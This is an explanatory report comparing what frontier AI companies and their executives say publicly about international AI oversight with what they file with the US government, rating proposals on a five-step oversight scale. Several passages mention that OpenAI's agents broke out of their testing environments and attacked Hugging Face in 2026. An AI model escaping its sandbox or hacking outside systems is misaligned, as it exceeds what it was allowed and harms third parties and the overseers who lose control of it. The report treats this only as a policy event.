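# What frontier AI companies say about global AI governance and what they file with governments

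## Which documents are compared, and what counts as international oversight

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Some of their leaders have called for international oversight of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2023. On 23 September 2026, he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the UN Security Council to cooperate on governing AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The companies also write to governments when an agency asks for views on AI policy. The question is whether they call for international oversight there too and, where they do not, why.

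International oversight means any arrangement in which a body that extends beyond one state assesses, sets rules for or restrains AI developers. This definition covers both a yearly conference and an inspectorate that could shut down a data centre, so the comparison must distinguish strong proposals from weak ones. It must also distinguish between types of document, because a speech and a legal disclosure are very different kinds of evidence.

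### Five kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it commits the company to | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | An executive, usually with staff | Diplomats, legislators, the press | Nothing in law; some reputation | Usually a video or transcript |
| Company essay | An executive or the policy team | The public, policymakers, employees | Nothing in law; the company can revise it | On the company's or author's own site |
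| Filing | Policy and legal staff | Officials who are drafting a policy | Nothing in law; a specific request on the record | Usually, by the agency or the company |
| Trade-association comment | The association's staff, after consulting members | The same officials | Nothing for any single member | Usually, by the agency or the association |
| Lobbying disclosure | Compliance staff or a hired lobbying firm | Record offices, journalists, researchers | Accuracy of the facts; no policy position | In a public database |

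A filing is a written comment that a company or association submits to a public body in answer to a formal call for input. In the United States the call is often a request for information (RFI), which an agency publishes before it decides on a policy. The agency may ignore the responses to an RFI, whereas it generally has to respond to significant comments on a proposed binding rule, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. The RFI for the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the Trump administration published in July 2025, included a notice that the government could reuse respondents' text without attribution.

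Speeches and filings are both fairly close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker if they are insincere, since nobody can sue a company for abandoning a policy view. But a specific request to an agency carries the risk that the agency may grant it, which gives a filing some weight that a general appeal to the world mostly lacks. A policy team that knows an administration dislikes an idea still has a reason to leave it out of a filing, even if the chief executive believes in it, so the filing is not necessarily more sincere than the speech.

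Trade associations lobby for their member companies, but their comments are often compromises, so a company may have argued against a paragraph that outsiders would quote to criticize it.

Lobbying disclosures are a reliable source of facts about a company's lobbying but include almost nothing about its opinions. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists reports every quarter how much it spent, which issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not have to report which side it took, so a disclosure can show that a company lobbied on an AI bill without showing whether it wanted the bill to pass.

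### The oversight scale

The oversight scale was created for this comparison, and no government or company uses it. It has five steps, and at each higher step the international body has more power over those it oversees.

1. Shared science and dialogue. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988, assesses published climate research and does no research of its own. Its reports inform governments and oblige them to do nothing. AI already has institutions of this kind. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes the UN's plan for a scientific panel of 40 members, and the UN also holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance each year.

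2. Voluntary standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards bodies and publishes technical standards, among them a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI. A firm can ignore an ISO standard unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

3. Outside certification. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited how well its member states supervise aviation safety. The fit is loose, since ICAO audits governments and leaves the certifying of airlines to them. It also cannot ground an aircraft. The pressure comes from elsewhere: other states can restrict flights from a country whose oversight falls short. For AI, an outside body would check a developer, or the developer's national regulator, against a standard, and access to markets could depend on the result.

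4. Binding inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors use accounts, seals, cameras and visits to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. The agency's board can report a breach to the Security Council.

5. Power to halt development. No international body holds this power over AI. The nearest historical proposal is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected and the plan failed. National regulators do have such powers; the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, can order a reactor to shut down.

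An IAEA-style body, meaning an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, belongs on step four. The IAEA cannot close a facility by its own decision, so the comparison does not by itself imply a power to stop AI development. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises admit IAEA inspectors only under voluntary agreements. A faithful copy for AI could therefore exempt the leading AI powers from compulsory inspection, which most advocates presumably do not want.

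Inspection also requires something to inspect. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI agreements would require advances in verification software and hardware because states may not trust one another. The transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), also shows how easily speakers conflate the steps, since Secretary-General António Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety in a single sentence as precedents for AI.

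Placing a real statement on the scale takes some judgement. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked the Council for agreements against AI-assisted biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Common testing standards are on step two if developers may decline them. "Verification" could mean step three or step four, depending on who verifies and whether a developer can refuse. The scale measures the powers of bodies, so the weapons ban, which has no named enforcer, gets no step. The fair reading of an ambiguous statement is the lowest step that its words clearly support.

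### An international body or a group of allies

The scale leaves out membership, which can matter as much as power. The IAEA and ICAO both include rival countries. A US-led group of allies could share science, write standards and even inspect its members' laboratories without China as a member, and it might exist partly to keep China behind. A company can support such a group and oppose a UN agency without contradicting itself.

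The US government has made this distinction publicly. At the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework, as Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. China objects to such partnerships, and its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should not band together into a "petty us-versus-them clique", according to FinanzNachrichten's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

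A third arrangement is a direct deal between the two rivals, the US and China. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) distinguishes coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China agreement on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes. The comparison therefore records which states would belong as well as which step a proposal reaches. If an executive calls for global cooperation in a speech and the company asks for cooperation among democracies in its filing, the company's position is narrower in the filing, even though the step may be the same. Export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips or model access abroad, are a separate matter because they restrict foreign buyers and place no international body over the developer.

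### The US position that filers faced

The United States mostly backed international work on AI until 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the country endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, supported the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a UN General Assembly resolution in 2024. The United States also hosted the Security Council's second formal debate on AI in late 2024.

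President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on 20 January 2025 and signed his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, three days later. The new order made American dominance in AI US policy and gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan. It does not mention international bodies. In February the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's non-binding declaration, but CSIS notes that officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance.

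When companies wrote their comments for the AI Action Plan, which were due on 15 March 2025, the administration was plainly cool towards regulation and multilateral texts but had announced no doctrine on a global AI body. It set one out later that year. In the July plan, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese influence over them is growing. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted by Klare. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, remarked on the change of tone from the debate that the United States had hosted less than a year before.

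The Kratsios speech of September 2025 can't explain why a company left international oversight out of its filing that March, though the company may have guessed where the administration was heading. The speech could help explain omissions in later filings, because by then policy teams in Washington knew the administration's position.

CSIS gives two further reasons for the stance. The administration wants to set standards in practice by exporting American chips, models and software, which leaves little for a UN body to do. It also doubts the danger such a body would manage. Kratsios described concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

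He repeated the rejection at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Trump made it at the General Assembly on 22 September. The next day Kratsios gave the Security Council a slightly fuller version. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue on emerging technologies and ruled out a "global regulator". He therefore accepted step one on the oversight scale, on condition that it does not lead to further steps.

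The United States has not changed its position on an international body since October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Six days later, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian account, gives 42 abstentions. The vote is a poor measure of who wants oversight, because Russia proposed the draft, Western objections were mainly about sharing technology, and France, an EU member, had called for an international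 framework to regulate AI two months earlier.

The United States has moved somewhat further in its direct talks with China. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both agreements are between the two governments only, and no outside body checks compliance.

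### Rules for a fair comparison

A company's filings should be compared with that company's own speeches, because companies take different positions, even at the same event. According to CSIS, when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about closing capacity gaps between countries, while Meta encouraged other governments to follow America's AI Action Plan. Comparing Smith's speech with a Meta filing would show a disagreement between the two companies, not an inconsistency within either one.

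The documents compared should be close in date, ideally within a few months of each other. Altman's 2023 proposal and a March 2025 filing fall on either side of a change of administration. The September 2026 speeches came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts in its background to the Council meeting. People change their minds after events like that, so a wide gap in dates can show that a company changed its position, but it is weak evidence that the company held two positions at once.

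What a company says also depends on what the public body asked. The 2025 RFI sought priority actions for a plan whose stated purpose was American dominance. Its long list of possible topics included international collaboration, so a company could raise an IAEA-style body, but the RFI did not ask whether the world needed one, and space in a filing is limited. The Security Council invited executives to discuss international security, so they had little reason to focus on topics such as permits for power lines.

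This is why silence on international oversight proves little. An omission means more if the call for input named the subject, or if the company used the same filing to raise other matters that nobody had asked about. It means still more if the chief executive was campaigning for the idea in the same months. Even then, it shows at most that the company gave the idea low priority when addressing that reader. A claim that a company opposes international oversight needs a passage in which the company argues against it.

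## What executives say in speeches, op-eds and essays

Three chief executives, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have made most of the prominent calls for international oversight from frontier AI companies. The leaders of Microsoft, Meta and xAI have more often endorsed other people's proposals or stayed out of the debate, so a gap between speeches and filings will be easier to find at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

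The table lists the main statements by date. Each statement's step is the lowest one on the oversight scale that its wording clearly supports. A dash means the speaker proposed no international body or standard.

| Date | Statement | Audience | Who would take part | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI essay on superintelligence | The public | Every developer above a threshold | 4 |
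| 25 July 2024 | Altman, *Washington Post* op-ed | US readers | The US and its allies | 2 |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman, Senate testimony | US senators | – | – |
| 19 February 2026 | Altman, New Delhi speech | An AI summit | "The world" | 1, or 4 if he meant the IAEA comparison literally |
| 13 May 2026 | Chris Lehane of OpenAI, remarks | The press | A US-led group including China | 1 |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI memo | The public | "The world" | 2 |
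| June 2026 | Amodei, policy essay | US policymakers | Democracies first | 2 |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 lunch at Évian | Heads of government | Democracies, led by the US | 2 |
| 1 July 2026 | Altman, *Financial Times* op-ed | Readers worldwide | Those who follow a US-led forum's rules | 3 |
| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The US government | Unspecified | – |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, essay on pacing | The public and governments | Democracies, then authoritarian states | 2 |
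| 23 September 2026 | Altman and Amodei, UN briefing | The Security Council | All states | 1 (Altman), 2 (Amodei) |

### From an inspectorate to a coalition

The strongest and oldest proposal is in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, an essay about future AI systems far more capable than human experts, which Altman and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published in May 2023. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. That is step four, plus a power over deployment that the IAEA does not have over reactors. They also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability, backed by the new organisation. This limit comes close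 to step five, but they offered it as one option among several and did not propose a power to stop development altogether.

OpenAI's May 2023 essay "Governance of superintelligence" proposed that companies start by voluntarily adopting parts of an international regime and that individual countries follow. The regime would not require licences or audits for smaller models, and each country would decide what an AI may say. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, so even in 2023 his support for regulation depended a good deal on the specific rules.

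By July 2024, Altman was calling for a US-led coalition with fewer members than his earlier proposal. He wrote in a *Washington Post* op-ed that AI would be led either by the United States and its allies or by authoritarian states, with "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) lists the four tasks he set for the coalition: security measures to protect its lead, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways for the world to agree on norms for AI. Only the last concerns oversight. Altman's example for it was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names mainly through contracts. He now treated an IAEA for AI as just one possible model, so the op-ed supports step two at most.

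Altman used the phrase "U.S.-led global coalition" in an interview with Axios (2024) that accompanied the op-ed. "Global" there describes the coalition's geographic reach. Not every country could join, since the purpose was to keep ahead of China and Russia.

### The first half of 2025

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, about two months after the companies filed their comments on the AI Action Plan. The hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", dealt mainly with chips, energy and competition with China. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU towards government approval before release, Altman said it would be disastrous. In May 2023 he had told another Senate panel that the United States should license the most powerful models.

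Altman had publicly changed his position on domestic licensing. The exchange is much weaker evidence of his views on international oversight, because Cruz was asking about American and European rules. A person could oppose a licensing office in Washington and still want international inspectors for superintelligence, although the two positions are in some tension.

Amodei's public appearances that spring also stressed competition. On 10 March, five days before comments on the AI Action Plan were due, he spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event. The council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) describes the event as a discussion of US leadership in AI and of innovation in an era of strategic competition.

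Executives kept talking about international governance in early 2025. After the Paris summit in February, Amodei issued a statement that called the meeting a missed opportunity and asked governments to give security risks more attention at the next one. He also insisted that democracies keep the lead. Hassabis was still describing an international research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with an IAEA-like monitor beside it. The evidence that executives went quiet is limited to Altman, and even for him it comes largely from a hearing about a different subject. A general silence among AI executives therefore does not explain why any company that left international oversight out of its March 2025 filing did so.

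### The IAEA comparison returns

On 19 February 2026, Altman revived the nuclear comparison at the AI summit in New Delhi, where Kratsios repeated the American rejection of global governance. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "we expect the world may need something like an IAEA". He wanted such a body for international coordination and, above all, to respond quickly as circumstances change. He also said centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

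The comparison points to step four, but governments could perform the functions he named, coordinating and reacting quickly, without inspecting laboratories. He and his co-founders had listed the authority's powers in 2023, but in New Delhi he listed none and added the qualifiers "expect" and "may". He still raised the idea at a summit where the US government was arguing against it.

On 13 May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In the remarks that Bloomberg Government attributes to him, Lehane described only a "global governance mechanism" that would make AI systems safer and more resilient. He gave it no powers that would place it above step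 one, although The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) made it sound like an enforcer.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, returned to the subject in a memo on 8 June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that the world should "ultimately" have an international organisation through which the leading AI projects could coordinate to make a catastrophe less likely. One of the organisation's goals would be to enable the world to take coordinated action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". News reports at the time made the proposal sound stronger, presenting it as support for a world body that could slow or even pause AI development. Gizmodo, for instance, described an organisation to oversee AI "and to slow it down, if necessary".

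Altman and Pachocki did not use the word "pause". Anthropic had used it about a week earlier, when it backed an option to "slow or temporarily pause" AI research, as Semafor reported, and the coverage may have conflated the two statements. Altman and Pachocki wrote that "the world" would take action and that the organisation would make this possible. That description fits a secretariat that gathers evidence and hosts negotiations as well as it fits an agency that can order a laboratory to slow down. The memo supports step two because it also calls for shared safety standards. It comes close to step five only if the reader assumes that the organisation could order a slowdown, a power the memo does not mention.

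In the same memo, they set a goal of building an automated AI researcher and expected AI systems to do a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They saw no conflict here, because they think solving alignment (making AI systems reliably follow human intentions) will itself require AI help. Still, they gave a date for this acceleration, while the only timing they gave for slowing down was "ultimately".

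Semafor also noted that both companies had recently filed for stock-market listings. Prospective investors were presumably among the readers, though it is not clear that talk of slowing down would help sell shares.

### The G7 lunch and Altman's US-led forum

On 17 June 2026 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and other technology executives joined the G7 leaders and their guests for lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. The lunch was closed to the press, so accounts of it rely heavily on company briefings and unnamed sources.

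Altman's words come from OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) quotes him as proposing "an international forum for discussion" that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate. These functions belong to steps one and two. His reported sentence doesn't limit which nations could join, but Lehane later did. In Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Lehane describes a forum for "the different democratic countries" and hopes that common standards will help secure their continued access to frontier models.

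Five weeks earlier, Lehane had wanted China in the body. He may have meant two separate institutions, or one that would start with democracies and expand. He may also have changed the membership to suit the occasion, since his May remarks answered a question about the China summit and his June remarks followed a lunch with the G7. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and which he once chaired. China is a member of that board, so the comparison fits the May version better.

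An unnamed source told CNBC that Amodei had asked for a US-led coalition that would exclude China. PYMNTS attributes the call to exclude China to the executives as a group, but the source was describing Amodei's remarks. The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) applies it to trade in chips and components, which would make it an export control rather than a rule about who may discuss safety. In either account, Amodei wanted the members to cooperate against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

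Access was urgent for the other governments present because, days earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models. Anthropic considered the restrictions unwarranted. President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the fact that the US recognized such models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", as Capacity reported. A country might have hoped that joining a US-led forum would bring it better treatment.

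Altman made this exchange explicit in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and provide AI access to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". His models were aviation safety, international financial standards and the IAEA, and he thought the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". Because access would depend on compliance, the op-ed reaches step three, one step above his reported remarks at Évian two weeks earlier.

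Altman did not explain how anyone would check compliance. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into.

"US-led" could mean that Washington chairs discussions among equals or that other countries adopt American rules. OpenAI seems to lean towards the second meaning. On 15 July Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, together with a future federal standard, as groundwork for "a US-led global framework". In that sequence, American legislators write the rules and foreign governments join later, so the framework would be international but other countries would have had little part in drafting it.

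### Who would oversee whom

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each published regulatory proposals in the summer of 2026. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should have authority over the developer.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed US regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A federal agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, would run the tests. The government could then block a release. Abroad, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies with compatible standards, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs", so no international body would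 have authority over the American regulator or Anthropic.

Hassabis preferred a body funded by industry and overseen by the US government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his proposal to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI body would review models before release. Review would be voluntary at first, but passing it could later become a condition for entering the market.

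At the G7 lunch, Hassabis proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, a CNN report, calls his idea "a new international standards body", which omits the U.S. leadership. As Brookings describes the proposal, allies would cooperate with the body but probably would not control it.

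Of the three, only Altman's forum would put developers under an international body. According to Axios, it would certify countries as well as companies and use access to models and markets to exert pressure. The forum seems unlikely to use that pressure against the United States, which would lead it, so it would probably supervise American companies only as strictly as the US government allowed.

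Axios also reports a fear of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, and most start-ups do not. That is a reason to suspect the motives behind the purely American proposals as much as those behind Altman's.

### Criticism of groups that leave countries out

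In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall objected that Altman's op-ed did not mention the UN. Both served on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB-AI), so they have a stake in the UN process. Their article appeared on 6 July, five days after the op-ed and on the day the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. They acknowledged that a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise. But the UN process gives every country a seat, including the many that lack the means to regulate frontier AI and would otherwise have to adopt rules written elsewhere.

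They disagree with Altman mostly about who decides, and they do not want more coercion than he does. The international AI agency they propose would maintain scientific evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. Most of these functions belong to steps one and two, below the conditional access in Altman's plan. They would let a coalition of willing states start the work before everyone agreed.

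Altman had a practical reason to avoid the UN, though it may not have been his actual reason. The US government had already rejected a UN role, and a body without the United States would have little power over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A US-led forum is more likely to include the United States, where these companies operate, but it would also give the country the most control.

Amodei's coalition has attracted a similar objection. The Decoder called the essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Toda Peace Institute published a critique that describes the coalition as "a closed group of states" and argues that it would struggle with verification and legitimacy. A biological weapon made with AI help would threaten people in every country, and it could be made in a country that the safety regime leaves out.

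The criticism is fair about how Amodei's coalition would begin. He proposed sharing chips among members and denying them to adversaries, and he wanted the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Anthropic argues similarly in a company essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead and can thereby shape the rules. The criticism is less fair about Amodei's ultimate aim, since he wrote that the entire world would ideally join. He would admit less naturally aligned countries if they met the coalition's standards. That would exclude a government that refused to give up AI-powered repression, and he clearly had China in mind.

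Brookings raised a different objection to the G7 proposal. Its commentary argues that voluntary standards would amount to suggestions and that civil society should help to write them. The precedents it gives are useful for reading the scale. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 against money laundering, issues standards and can blacklist countries in the eyes of the financial markets. National regulators enforce the bank capital rules that the Basel Committee writes. A standards body on step two can thus acquire real force if markets or national laws give it some, and none of the executives' accounts from Évian included such a mechanism. (Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence the authors.)

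### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

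The letter has no place on the scale because it asked one government for a capability rather than an institution. It does have an international element. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reads it as a call to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. That coordination could take different forms. IFP itself recommends that the United States develop guidelines and verification measures with China in bilateral talks, and that countries with national AI institutes work together.

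A signature commits only the signer, not their employer. Anthropic in effect endorsed the aim as a company, telling CNN that it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to pace AI development, "including the ability to slow it". 6abc reported that Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed, and that Google had not yet responded. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, signed and added that he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

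Pachocki went further in his 6 September essay, *An Alien Mind*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, and wanted governments to prioritize "coordination on future AI development". According to the newsletter writer Mink, he also wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Since a purely national regulator would satisfy him, the essay is evidence that he supports enforcement but only weak evidence that he supports an international enforcer. It also gives no threshold at which a slowdown would begin.

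Six days later, Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He said pacing would give developers time to make models safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they had, without halting training.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work on a bank's premises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with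 authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei added that the three parts need not happen strictly in order.

The evaluators would be the most intrusive part of the plan, and they would not answer to any international body. The common standards among companies in democratic countries support step two. Coordination with authoritarian states could in principle go much further, but Amodei seems to have had a treaty between governments in mind. In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci notes that the essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In those talks the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check each other's missiles with their own satellites, without an international agency.

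Amodei also did not want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state-backed *Global Times* responded that his real aim was to exclude China from the global governance of AI, NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports. This exaggerates what the September essay proposes, because the last part of its plan includes authoritarian governments. It is more plausible that China would end up excluded in practice. Falcucci doubts that China would negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and a government that expects chip controls to continue either way has less to gain from an agreement.

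Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying, "Whoever wins AI wins."

### The Security Council briefing

Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France and attended by American and Chinese representatives. It was the broadest international audience either had addressed on AI governance that year. Both spoke of cooperation among all states, and in press accounts neither limited it to democracies.

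Altman spoke in general terms about international governance. He said that decisions about AI must involve accountable governments and that "at the international level, this will require cooperation", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He added that competing countries had sometimes come together over a powerful new technology and must do so now. The reports mention neither an IAEA for AI nor the US-led forum from his July op-ed. He was more definite about his own industry, saying that AI companies had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, according to Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*.

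Amodei's requests included a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and common standards for testing models. According to Zee News, he also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. That again resembles arms control between governments more than an inspectorate with its own staff, so the common testing standards, on step two, remain his firmest request.

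Amodei's tone changed more than his policy between June and September. In June he wanted democracies strong enough to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. In September, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), he told a council that includes China and Russia that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone". The positions are compatible, since a government can withhold chips from a rival and still agree with that rival that neither will help terrorists make pathogens. But the September speech, given in New York, gave little sign of how much of his programme consists of keeping China behind.

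Two other speakers challenged parts of the companies' case. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio told the Council that governments should not accept the claim that AI companies "are trapped in a race", because the race results from the companies' own choices. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. His account is a problem for any plan in which safety depends on the United States controlling access to the best systems.

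Amodei's call for countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents was probably the request with the best immediate prospects. Arab News reported that Washington and Beijing were already discussing a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. Neither government would have to accept a new institution.

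## What the companies asked of the US government in writing

In March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each told the Trump administration what they wanted in its AI Action Plan. None of them asked for an international body to oversee AI developers. Most of their many requests about other countries concerned where American chips should go, which foreign rules Washington should resist, and how allies could help the United States stay ahead of China. Google came closest to shared oversight by proposing that governments accept one another's tests of frontier models.

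### The request and the responses

The officials preparing the plan asked for comments on 6 February, in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). They sought the "highest priority policy actions" for sustaining American dominance in AI and for keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. Three of the 19 topics they suggested clearly gave companies a chance to argue for international oversight: international collaboration, technical and safety standards, and "risks, regulation and governance". Respondents could also raise any other relevant topic. But in the same notice the officials criticised President Biden's AI order for hampering innovation with government requirements, so companies had no reason to think the administration wanted more of them.

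Each organisation could send one response of up to 15 pages. Google used 12 and Anthropic 10, so a lack of space doesn't explain what they left out. OpenAI used all 15, partly to discuss college savings plans and the supply of gas turbines.

Published counts of the responses differ. The law firm Mintz (2025) gave an early count of 8,755 on 21 March. The White House (2025) reported more than 10,000 when it released the comments in April, and NITRD, the federal programme that collected them, lists 10,068 in its archive.

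AI companies were a small share of those who made submissions. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) also summarises submissions from venture capitalists, newspaper publishers, telecoms companies and nonprofits. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, wanted federal oversight of safety protocols for advanced AI. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The article describes the requests of six nonprofits, and none of its summaries mentions an international body. Each summary is only a sentence or two long, so this is only weak evidence that the idea wasn't prominent even among groups with no AI products to sell.

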